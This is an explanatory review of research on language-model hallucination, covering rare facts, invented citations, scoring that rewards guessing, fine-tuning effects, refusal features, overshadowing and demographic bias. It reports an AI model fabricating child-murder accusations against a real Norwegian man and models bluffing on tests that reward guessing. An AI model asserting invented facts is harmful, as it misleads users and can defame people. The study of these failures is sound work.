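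BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The count is a rough measure, because not every matching document contains the answer. When the researchers read the documents for a sample of 300 questions, a third contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% had some relevant information. So ten matching documents may contain the fact only three or four times. Even so, these facts appear more than once in the corpus, and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors on them.

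The language models that Kandpal and colleagues tested failed on questions about rare facts because they had not learned the facts well enough to answer without help. The questions were not harder. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest related training documents, and the models showed the same pattern when given the paragraph containing the answer.

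The researchers then took 100 questions from each level of frequency, deleted every matching document from the C4 corpus and trained a new model on what was left. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that had originally had many matching documents, while both did about equally badly on questions that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the new model also had less training, which may account for some of the drop. The experiment is still stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers controlled which facts were missing.

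Adding another general web corpus would probably not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues took one set of questions and ranked them by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, including Wikipedia and three large collections of web text. The rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in the others, presumably because the corpora all draw on what the same people put online.

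Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a simpler measure, monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. They wrote about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, and tested ten models on them. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and a version of GPT-3, which was far larger, got 19%. Larger models did clearly better only on the more popular subjects.

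Popularity made almost no difference when the question was which country something is in, and accuracy was high even for obscure subjects. Mallen and colleagues think the models often guessed from the name, as a person might guess that someone called Giuseppe is Italian. This fits the idea that rarity matters most for arbitrary facts, since a name gives a clue to a country but very little clue to a film's director.

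Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models were better at recalling rare facts, but that accuracy rose slowly with size. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM had, to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents. They assumed that developers would change only the model's size. Developers have since also changed training data and methods and taught models to reason before answering, and results on obscure facts have improved a great deal.

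### Invented references

Academic references are useful for testing the effect of rarity outside quiz questions, because anyone can check whether an article exists. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for literature reviews on three mental disorders. Depression is very widely studied, binge eating disorder is studied less, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, is the least studied of the three. The researchers requested one general review and one review of digital treatments for each disorder. They then searched for all of the model's 176 references in several databases and on publishers' websites.

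| Disorder | References | Invented | Real references without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 68 | 6% | 64% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 28% | 60% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 29% | 29% |

The invented references often looked genuine. Most had a DOI, the permanent code that identifies an article, and 64% of these codes were real but belonged to unrelated articles. For binge eating disorder, narrowing the topic to digital treatments raised the share of invented references from 17% to 46%. For body dysmorphic disorder, the share was lower in the narrower review (24% versus 32%), but the numbers are too small to conclude much from this.

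The difference between depression and the other two disorders is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and it fits the results on quiz questions. But it is weaker evidence about training data, because nobody outside OpenAI can count how often each article appeared in GPT-4o's training data. The instructions may also have contributed. Each request asked for at least 20 references. There were over 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, but only about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. Requiring that many references on a small topic made the model more likely to invent some, even if it had learned the literature perfectly.

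### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare facts, describes why a model can lose a fact that was in its training data. Each training text shifts the model's parameters slightly to make that text more probable. A fact that appears 10,000 times shifts them 10,000 times in roughly the same direction, while a fact that appears once shifts them only once, and later training on more common material can undo that shift. Models also store many things in overlapping sets of parameters, and the resulting interference damages rare facts most.

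A model may learn a rare fact in training and still fail to output it. Many systems discard the least probable words before choosing the next one, and the right answer to an obscure question may be among those discarded.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but could not recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they showed the model the passage leading up to each fact and asked it to supply the missing detail. They counted a fact as stored if most of the gradable answers were correct. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a model might know that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, yet be unable to say which band played its first concert there.

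GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of 2025 from OpenAI and Google, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of all the facts. The leading models stored popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models get obscure facts wrong only because they never learned them.

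The 95% to 98% figure probably overstates how many of the rarest facts these models store. Every fact in the test came from Wikipedia, which developers favour as training data and many other websites copy. Calderon and colleagues also used web searches to discard facts whose questions lacked a single clear answer, which would tend to remove the worst-documented ones. A birthday that appears only in one local obituary would not have been in the test. Models may still get such facts wrong mainly because the facts were missing from the training data or the models failed to store them.

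### How the best models of 2026 do

Current models can usually give some correct information even about obscure subjects. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested them on rare facts for which sources give more than one answer. The three strongest models nearly always gave at least one of the documented answers, but gave all of them only about half the time. Kimi-K3, a model with more than a trillion parameters, did best at 52%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 at about 50% each. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and publicly available weights averaged 5%. An ordinary quiz would not reveal this problem, because it accepts one answer as correct.

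Reasoning helped here too, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points. Model size also clearly matters a lot, which fits Kandpal and colleagues' results better than the nearly flat long-tail scores in Mallen and colleagues' results. The comparison is loose, though, because these are different tests of different models.

A broader test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, measures factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its questions are difficult but not sorted by how often their answers appear in training data. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the first version, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, even though the current version leaves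 out questions that had become too easy.

Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Since its score is 67, it must answer about 12% wrong, and it declines or gives only a partial answer on the remaining 9% or so. This means that more than half of the time it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models give a wrong answer in only 4% of such cases, the lowest rate of any models tested. How often a model makes up facts is therefore partly separate from how often it lacks them.

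## Why does a model answer instead of saying that it does not know?

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*, the chatbot told him that he had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, at a pond near Trondheim in December 2020 and had received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT had invented the crimes, but Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* notes that it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. Davies (2025) reported in *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint* that the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. Noyb argued that the answer broke the accuracy requirement in European data protection law.

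A gap in the training data can explain why ChatGPT had no life story for Arve Holmen, but not why it made one up. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that when ChatGPT was later asked the same question, it mentioned business owners called Arve Holmen and said it was unsure whether they were the same person. OpenAI had presumably changed the chatbot by then, perhaps by letting it search the web.

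### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with p = 1/365, scores slightly more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that says "I don't know" when uncertain and one that always guesses. The second scores higher on every test of this kind. Only one of the ten tests they examined gives any credit for abstaining. It uses a language model to mark answers on a ten-point scale, and its marking guide may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer with some made-up details.

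If the test instead deducts k points for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining, the expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p). Answering therefore scores better than abstaining only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). A penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | 10% sure | 60% sure | 95% sure |
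|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.80 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.60 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.00 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) The main score in Artificial Analysis' factual recall test corresponds to a penalty of 1, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

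Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions, as some school examinations do. A single model could then do best at every threshold by comparing its confidence with the stated number. Otherwise, a developer has to choose between a bold model and a cautious one. They also want the change made in mainstream tests, such as those that check software fixes, because developers would give little weight to a separate hallucination test.

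The arithmetic is indisputable, but its effect on real models is less certain, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. Post-training also does not always reduce abstention. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, for biographies of 500 people. The version that had only learned to imitate example answers declined 9 times. The model declined 200 times after further training on which of two answers is preferable, and 229 times after a last stage that rewards answers that pass automatic checks. The last stage may have had little to do with biographies, but it evidently did not teach the model to guess when asked for one.

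### Example answers that go beyond what the model knows

Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If the examples contain details that the model has no basis for, it might learn to give unfounded details in other answers too.

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three widely used collections of human conversations for training chatbots to base their replies on a supplied passage. In samples of 200 replies from each collection, 62% to 67% contained something the passage did not support. Most of this was opinion, feeling or personal experience, which is normal in conversation but which a chatbot can only imitate. The researchers then trained three models on each collection, and in eight of the nine cases the model's replies went beyond the passage more often than the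 human replies did. GPT-2, for example, did so 81% of the time on a collection where people did so 62% of the time. In the ninth case, the model did so only 36% of the time, but 42% of its replies stuck to the passage without suiting the conversation, often because they copied large chunks of it. The training examples can explain why the models added unsupported material, but not why most of them added more than people had.

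For general chatbots, the equivalent problem is an example answer containing facts that the base model never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the base model each question many times, in different ways, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets with different proportions of unknown facts.

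The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than ones it already knew. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped early, because the model had learned few of them. Once it had memorised every example, accuracy on other questions fell in proportion to the share of unknown facts. When every example was unknown, accuracy on facts that the base model had known very well was 96% after early stopping and 56% after full training. A copy trained only on well-known facts stayed at 98%.

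Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the result on newer models and tested the common interpretation that the model had learned to bluff. They taught a model the countries of made-up places. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets train the model to assert facts it had no basis for, so both should teach bluffing equally well. But a million name-like places lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while a million codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 places, the drop grew steadily as the names became more like real ones, from 2 points for codes, through partly scrambled names, to 10 points for name-like words. The new facts seem to overwrite old facts about things with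 similar names.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related kind of damage in experiments with invented biographies. When all the training examples about one attribute, such as university major, were new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. The model also came to give less weight to the person's name when answering, so it could still give a plausible major, but often someone else's. Adding some known facts near the end of training largely repaired the problem.

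Both of these studies measure errors on facts that the model used to get right, not whether fine-tuning makes a model less likely to abstain on things it never knew. Becker and colleagues did test this, on a model with 4 billion parameters. They split example answers into separate claims and asked the base model five differently worded questions about each claim, twice over. A claim counted as known if the model gave correct answers to at least two of the questions and contradictory answers to no more than two. They then made three training sets, all with the same prompts for 1,777 answers and the same 302 refusals. All the factual claims were known in one set, half were in another, and none were in the third.

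The model trained only on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. The model trained on the half-and-half set declined 13, and the one trained on unknown claims declined 4. Since every set had the same number of refusals, the difference must come from the other answers. Those answers also differed somewhat in length between sets, but this seems unlikely to explain so large an effect. The difference probably arose because the first set contained answers only about things the model knew and refusals about things it did not, while the other sets also contained confident answers about things it did not know. So fine-tuning can apparently teach a model to answer beyond its knowledge, even if this does not explain the loss of accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

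### Names that are only half familiar

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal signal of whether it knows the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They classed a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong.

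One feature was active mostly on known names of all four kinds, such as "Yellow Submarine", and another mostly on unknown ones, such as "Turquoise Submarine", which is not a Beatles song. The researchers changed the strength of these features while the model answered questions. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse nearly every question about unknown subjects, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to make up details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in larger models.

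Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which had no training in refusal. This suggests that pretraining teaches a model to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, and that post-training then links refusal to that distinction.

Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and features for familiar subjects suppress them. The model answers when asked about Michael Jordan but declines when asked about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

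The same thing can happen without interference. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, recognition may suppress the refusal, and the model then fills in something plausible. This could easily happen with someone whose name appears in the training data only in a few lists or bylines. A few such mentions might therefore be more likely to cause a hallucination than none at all. This could have happened with Holmen, given the true details in the story, but those details could also have come from chance or from his other messages to the chatbot. Neither Anthropic nor Ferrando and colleagues estimated how many everyday hallucinations start this way, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

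### Things that do not exist

Questions about nonexistent things allow a much larger test, since any description of them must be made up. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) produced 62,411 plausible names for such things by recombining parts of real names. For instance, they spliced "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" with it to get "entermolecule chemistry". For events and titles, they joined a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word, as in "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. A web search of a sample suggested that 4.6% of the remaining names might refer to something real, but excluding these did not change the findings.

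Six widely used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters varied widely in how often they described something that does not exist. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 7% of its answers and Gemma 3 12B in 73%. Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.3 70B gave a meaning for 51% of the nonexistent terms in a smaller sample, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of one Gemma model described fewer invented medical terms than the general version (47% against 90%), while a legal version of a Mistral model described more invented legal terms (90% against 64%).

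The wording of the question made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 Google model, accepted that a nonexistent term was real only 6% of the time when asked directly, but supplied a meaning 42% of the time when asked what the term meant. For at least a third of the terms, it did not confirm that the term existed but still defined it. The model evidently had some indication that these terms were unfamiliar, but it often answered anyway when the question assumed they existed. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York.

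Jung and Gonen also compared nonexistent things with real ones that appeared at most 15 times in the corpus. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, abstention rates for nonexistent things had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare things, but only 0.31 with those for common things. A model that readily describes things that do not exist is therefore also likely to answer questions about rare real things, even though it has little information about them. These rates do not measure accuracy, though, and an answer about a rare real thing may be correct.

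Abstaining did not always show good judgement. The models that most often declined to describe nonexistent things also tended to decline more questions about common things. Jung and Gonen read 64 of the abstentions and found that 17% contained a falsehood about something else, such as a related event that never took place.

### Right answers that lose out

In the cases so far, the model lacked the fact. In others, it may have the right answer internally and still output a wrong one, as the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found suggest. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such answers inside eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 of Mallen and colleagues' questions about subjects of varying popularity. A model processes text in a series of layers, and only the last one determines the output. When a model failed to pick the first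 word (or piece of a word) of the right answer, the researchers checked whether the middle layers still favoured it over the answers to other questions of the same kind.

Ruscio and Thompson tried three methods of reading answers from the models' middle layers. Depending on the method and the model, they found the right answer there in 23% to 43% of failures. A control trained on random labels flagged 10% to 15%, so some of these readings are probably accidental. The three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, and the researchers avoid concluding that the model "knows" the answer.

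A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the models held some of these facts. The researchers found questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, and copied its internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one. This recovered the right first word in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. Whether the model produced a fact it held depended on the layout and instructions around the question.

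Ruscio and Thompson also directly strengthened the right answer to the level typical of the model's successes. This made the answer's first word the model's top choice in 83% to 92% of all failures, but the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38%. The edit requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it cannot be used as a remedy. For questions like these, "I don't know" would be better than a false answer, but it would also withhold an answer the model could have got right.

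### What abstention training costs

Becker and colleagues measured that downside. They rewrote a set of example answers, using their test for known claims to remove everything the base model could not reliably recall, and replaced an answer with a refusal when too little of it remained. They compared this recall filter with ordinary fine-tuning and with an existing confidence filter, which removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. Each resulting model wrote about 500 people with Wikipedia pages and 500 other subjects of many kinds. The table's figures for unsupported claims follow from the percentages Becker and colleagues report.

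| Subjects | Fine-tuning | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Ordinary | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| People | Confidence filter | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 |
| People | Recall filter | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 |
| Mixed | Ordinary | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 |
| Mixed | Confidence filter | 0 | 8,111 | 1,900 |
| Mixed | Recall filter | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 |

For the biographies of people, the recall filter removed about 7,000 unsupported claims but also 2,500 supported ones. For the mixed subjects, which the model knew better, it removed more supported claims than unsupported ones. If one error cancels out one correct claim, the filter is clearly worthwhile for the biographies but slightly harmful for the mixed subjects. If each error counts three times as much as a correct claim, the filter does better than ordinary fine-tuning on both.

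With the confidence filter, the model made almost as many supported claims as before, because it dropped doubtful details without refusing whole questions. But the filter did not help the model recognise invented concepts. On one set of questions about them, the model refused 38% with the confidence filter, 44% after ordinary fine-tuning and 66% with the recall filter. The recall filter also made the model refuse more questions that it should have answered. In another set, half the questions were ordinary and half had a nonexistent thing substituted for a real one. The recall filter raised the model's refusal rate from 51% to 79% on the unanswerable questions and from about 24% to 47% on the ordinary ones.

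These results come from one small model and short training runs, and the trade-off need not be so steep. Between the first and last stages of OLMo 3's post-training, its refusals on the biographies rose from 9 to 229, but its supported claims also rose slightly, from 4,638 to 4,860, and its unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 to 4,500. The later version wrote about far fewer people, but it gave slightly more detail on each, and more of that detail was correct.

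## How does a common fact push out a rarer one?

A model can also get a fact wrong because a more common fact shares most of its wording. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that completes "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. Many texts connect fame and North Korea with Kim. Only the word "singer" rules him out, and it had too little influence on the answer.

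Zhang and colleagues call this displacement "knowledge overshadowing." It differs from errors about facts that the corpus lacks or states only once. A model can get a fact wrong even when the corpus states it many times, if a competing fact appears far more often.

### The log-linear law

To measure overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues compare two sets of statements that share most of their wording but have different answers. One set is larger, so its answer is more common. They use four quantities:

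| Symbol | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| P | Relative popularity | Number of common statements divided by number of rarer ones |
| L | Relative length | Length of the whole prompt divided by length of the part that distinguishes the rarer fact |
| S | Model size | Number of parameters |
| R | Relative hallucination rate | How often the model gives the common answer to prompts about the rarer fact, divided by how often it gives that answer to prompts about the common one |

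In the North Korean example, the prompt has seven words and only "singer" distinguishes it from the common prompt, so L is 7. If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the common prompts, where that answer is right, and to 45% of the rarer ones, where it is wrong, R is 45/90, or 50%.

Zhang and colleagues found that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each of the other three quantities:

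R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The constants α, β and γ set how steep each line is. P_c, L_c and S_c are thresholds, the values at which each fitted line reaches zero. Each formula describes a change in one quantity while the other two stay fixed.

Doubling P raises R by α log(2P/P_c) − α log(P/P_c) = α log 2, whatever the starting value of P. Going from 5 common statements per rare one to 10 adds as much overshadowing as going from 50 to 100. If each doubling added 10 percentage points, raising P from 5 to 40, which is three doublings, would add 30 points. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since it gives negative rates below the threshold P_c and rates that grow without limit above it.

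Because of the effect of L, padding a question can make the model ignore the word that matters. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when the box was opened, and it answered 0%. When they described the box at greater length, still saying the cat was dead, it answered 50%, the usual answer for the live cat in the original thought experiment.

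### Controlled data and real corpora

Zhang and colleagues derived the law by training models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on sentences made of random words and word pieces. They varied P from 2 to 100. The data contained no false statements, so the models could not have copied their errors.

The common statements in these data each have their own distinguishing part but share the same answer. When P is 100, the training data therefore contain 100 examples of a rule and one exception to it. Applying the rule to the exception is an error, but one would expect it from a system that learns general patterns.

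The researchers then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary English. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and a model trained on such a set tends to answer Dubai for all six. The law, with constants fitted to the random-word experiments, predicted the hallucination rates in these tests with an average error of 8.0% of the actual rate, which would be 4 percentage points if the actual rate were 50%. This is good evidence that the law holds beyond random words, though the researchers still controlled the proportions of common and rare answers.

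Zhang and colleagues have much less evidence from an ordinary pretrained model. They gave OLMo five prompts and counted related mentions in Dolma, its public training corpus. Mentions of female nurses outnumbered those of male nurses by about 22 to 1, and when asked for outstanding male nurses, OLMo included a woman in its list. The researchers counted no mentions of female AI scientists, so OLMo's error on that prompt looks more like a result of missing data than of overshadowing. Five chosen prompts show that overshadowing can occur in a real model, but they are not enough to estimate how often it does. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet count precisely how often a large natural corpus states a fact, because people can word it in so many ways.

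### Do larger models do this more?

R rises with model size, yet Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models recall more rare facts. Both can be true because R counts only one kind of error. Suppose two models answer all the common questions correctly. On the rarer questions, the small model is right 20% of the time, gives the common answer 30% of the time and gives some other answer 50% of the time. The large model is right 40% of the time, gives the common answer 50% of the time and gives some other answer 10% of the time. R is 30% for the small model and 50% for the large one, even though the large model makes fewer errors.

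The amount of training also matters. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random-word data and measured overshadowing throughout training. It often rose to nearly 100% early on and finally fell to zero. Larger models both peaked and recovered sooner.

According to Huang and colleagues, common statements account for most of the model's total error at first, so training mostly reduces the error on those. Once the model has learned them, rare statements make up a larger share of the remaining error, and training starts to reduce that too. A larger dataset slowed the recovery because it contained more distinct exceptions to learn.

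These results suggest that the law describes a stage of training more than a permanent property of large models. Huang and colleagues think overshadowing persists in real models because their corpora are so large and varied that training never fully corrects their errors on rare facts. This explanation extrapolates from small models, but it fits the evidence that larger models learn both the rule and its exceptions faster.

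### Subtracting the common answer

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, called CoDA, that needs no further training. It removes one word at a time from the prompt and checks how the model's probabilities for the next word change. If removing a word makes little difference, the model was probably ignoring it. CoDA then scores each candidate answer y as

log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the ignored word)

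Qwen named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, as a very famous African researcher in machine learning. If adding the word "African" to the prompt lowered Bengio's probability from 40% to 30% and raised an African researcher's from 0.5% to 5%, CoDA would pick the African researcher, whose probability rose tenfold while Bengio's fell. To keep out nonsense, CoDA considers only answers with at least 1% of the top answer's probability.

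On one task in Zhang and colleagues' own test of overshadowing, CoDA raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 21.6% to 49.5%. A Llama model of the same size improved from 28.8% to 41.9% at ending proverbs with an unusual word that the prompt specified, and from 8.5% to 26.8% at answering from a passage that contradicted what the model had learned. The models still failed more than half the time on all three tasks. CoDA also slightly lowered Llama's scores on two of five general tests, by 1.8 and 1.5 points, and raised them on the other three. Some loss is likely because the common answer is usually right.

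### Which wrong answers models give

If common facts displace rarer ones, wrong answers should tend to be more popular than right ones. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured the popularity of a person or place by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it, and the association between an answer and the question's subject by how many Wikipedia articles mention both.

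Depending on the topic, about 40% to 70% of wrong answers were more popular than the correct answer, and 20% to 40% appeared more often with the question's subject than the correct answer did. Naming a film's producer instead of its director is an error of the second kind. The 40% figure is weak evidence of a bias towards popular answers, because wrong answers picked at random from the same pool as the correct ones would be more popular about half the time.

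The pull toward common answers was clearest for birthplaces. The typical wrong city had 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the right one, and ChatGPT often repeated the same cities. For films, the typical wrong director had fewer editions than the right one, 5 compared with 21. Overshadowing may not explain even the birthplace result. More players come from big cities, so a model that never learned a player's birthplace would be right more often if it guessed a big city.

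Popular errors are also harder to catch. Six models gave their wrong answers an average probability of 0.765. For films and songs, a wrong answer tended to get a higher probability if it appeared more often with the question's subject, and this link was no weaker in a 32-billion-parameter model than in a 7-billion-parameter one from the same family. Right answers were usually associated even more strongly with the subject, so counting how often an answer and the subject appear together can help separate right answers from wrong ones. Ni and colleagues trained a small program to judge whether an answer was right, and adding these counts to the model's own confidence raised the program's accuracy from 77% to 83%.

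### When the model can recall both facts

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models choose a wrong answer even when they can recall the facts that rule it out. The researchers wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact to each that excluded one of them. The models had to choose which of the two scientists was described, without searching the web. The researchers also asked the models separately about the deciding fact for each scientist.

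| Model | Reasoning | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 37.2% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | 10.6% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 53% |

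For every model, at most 5.5% of errors occurred when both facts were unknown. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight versions made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could therefore compare the scientists well enough when given the facts. More reasoning greatly improved the results for Claude and DeepSeek but barely changed them for GPT and Gemini. Gemini's low error rates may be artificially low, because the researchers had used Gemini to write the questions.

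Fame alone doesn't explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that specific associations compete, such as the one between a person and an award, and that a strong association can override the fact that rules the person out. For instance, a model might pick Einstein over Fermi for a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, because texts so often connect Einstein with relativity.

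They support this with a theorem in which the more frequent association overrides the rarer one. But the theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations, which is close to assuming the result. They also did not measure how often any association appeared in the training data. The experiment shows that models often fail to use facts they can recall, but the role of frequency remains a hypothesis.

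A second test used 500 everyday choices in which a familiar association conflicts with a stated need. In the motivating example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates on the test ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

### False associations about groups of people

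The same competition can produce false statements about groups of people. Zhang and colleagues counted non-Black scientists about eight times as often as Black scientists in the Dolma corpus. When they asked OLMo for a list of outstanding Black scientists, it included two white people, an Asian person and an actress.

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) examined which racial and ethnic groups models associate with which diseases. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for these groups in the Pile, a public training corpus. They then measured the probability models assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups for each disease. For 15 of the diseases, they could also rank the groups by actual US prevalence.

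White people came first in the corpus for 87 of the 89 diseases, while Indigenous people often had the highest actual prevalence. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with actual prevalence. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, no model scored above 0.35, and the median was −0.05.

A model could get the test sentences right and still score badly in this comparison. The sentences are about which group most patients belong to, but prevalence is the share of a group that has a disease. White Americans are a majority of the population, so they can be most of the patients even when another group has a higher prevalence.

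The link to corpus counts was also mixed. Models trained only on the Pile usually matched its counts better than they matched actual prevalence, especially for gender. But the racial group they ranked first was often not the one with the highest count, and larger models matched the gender counts less closely. The counts are rough, since "white" also appears in "white blood cells".

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a medical language model. In 7 of 12 comparisons, the model's association between a word and a racial group was the opposite of the one in the corpus. For example, "refused" was more common in text about Black patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for them. Counts of words that appear together are therefore a poor predictor of a model's output.

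Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of US patients with 18 conditions. They then compared each demographic group's share of the descriptions with its share of real patients. The median over-representation of Black patients was 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4 in earlier research.

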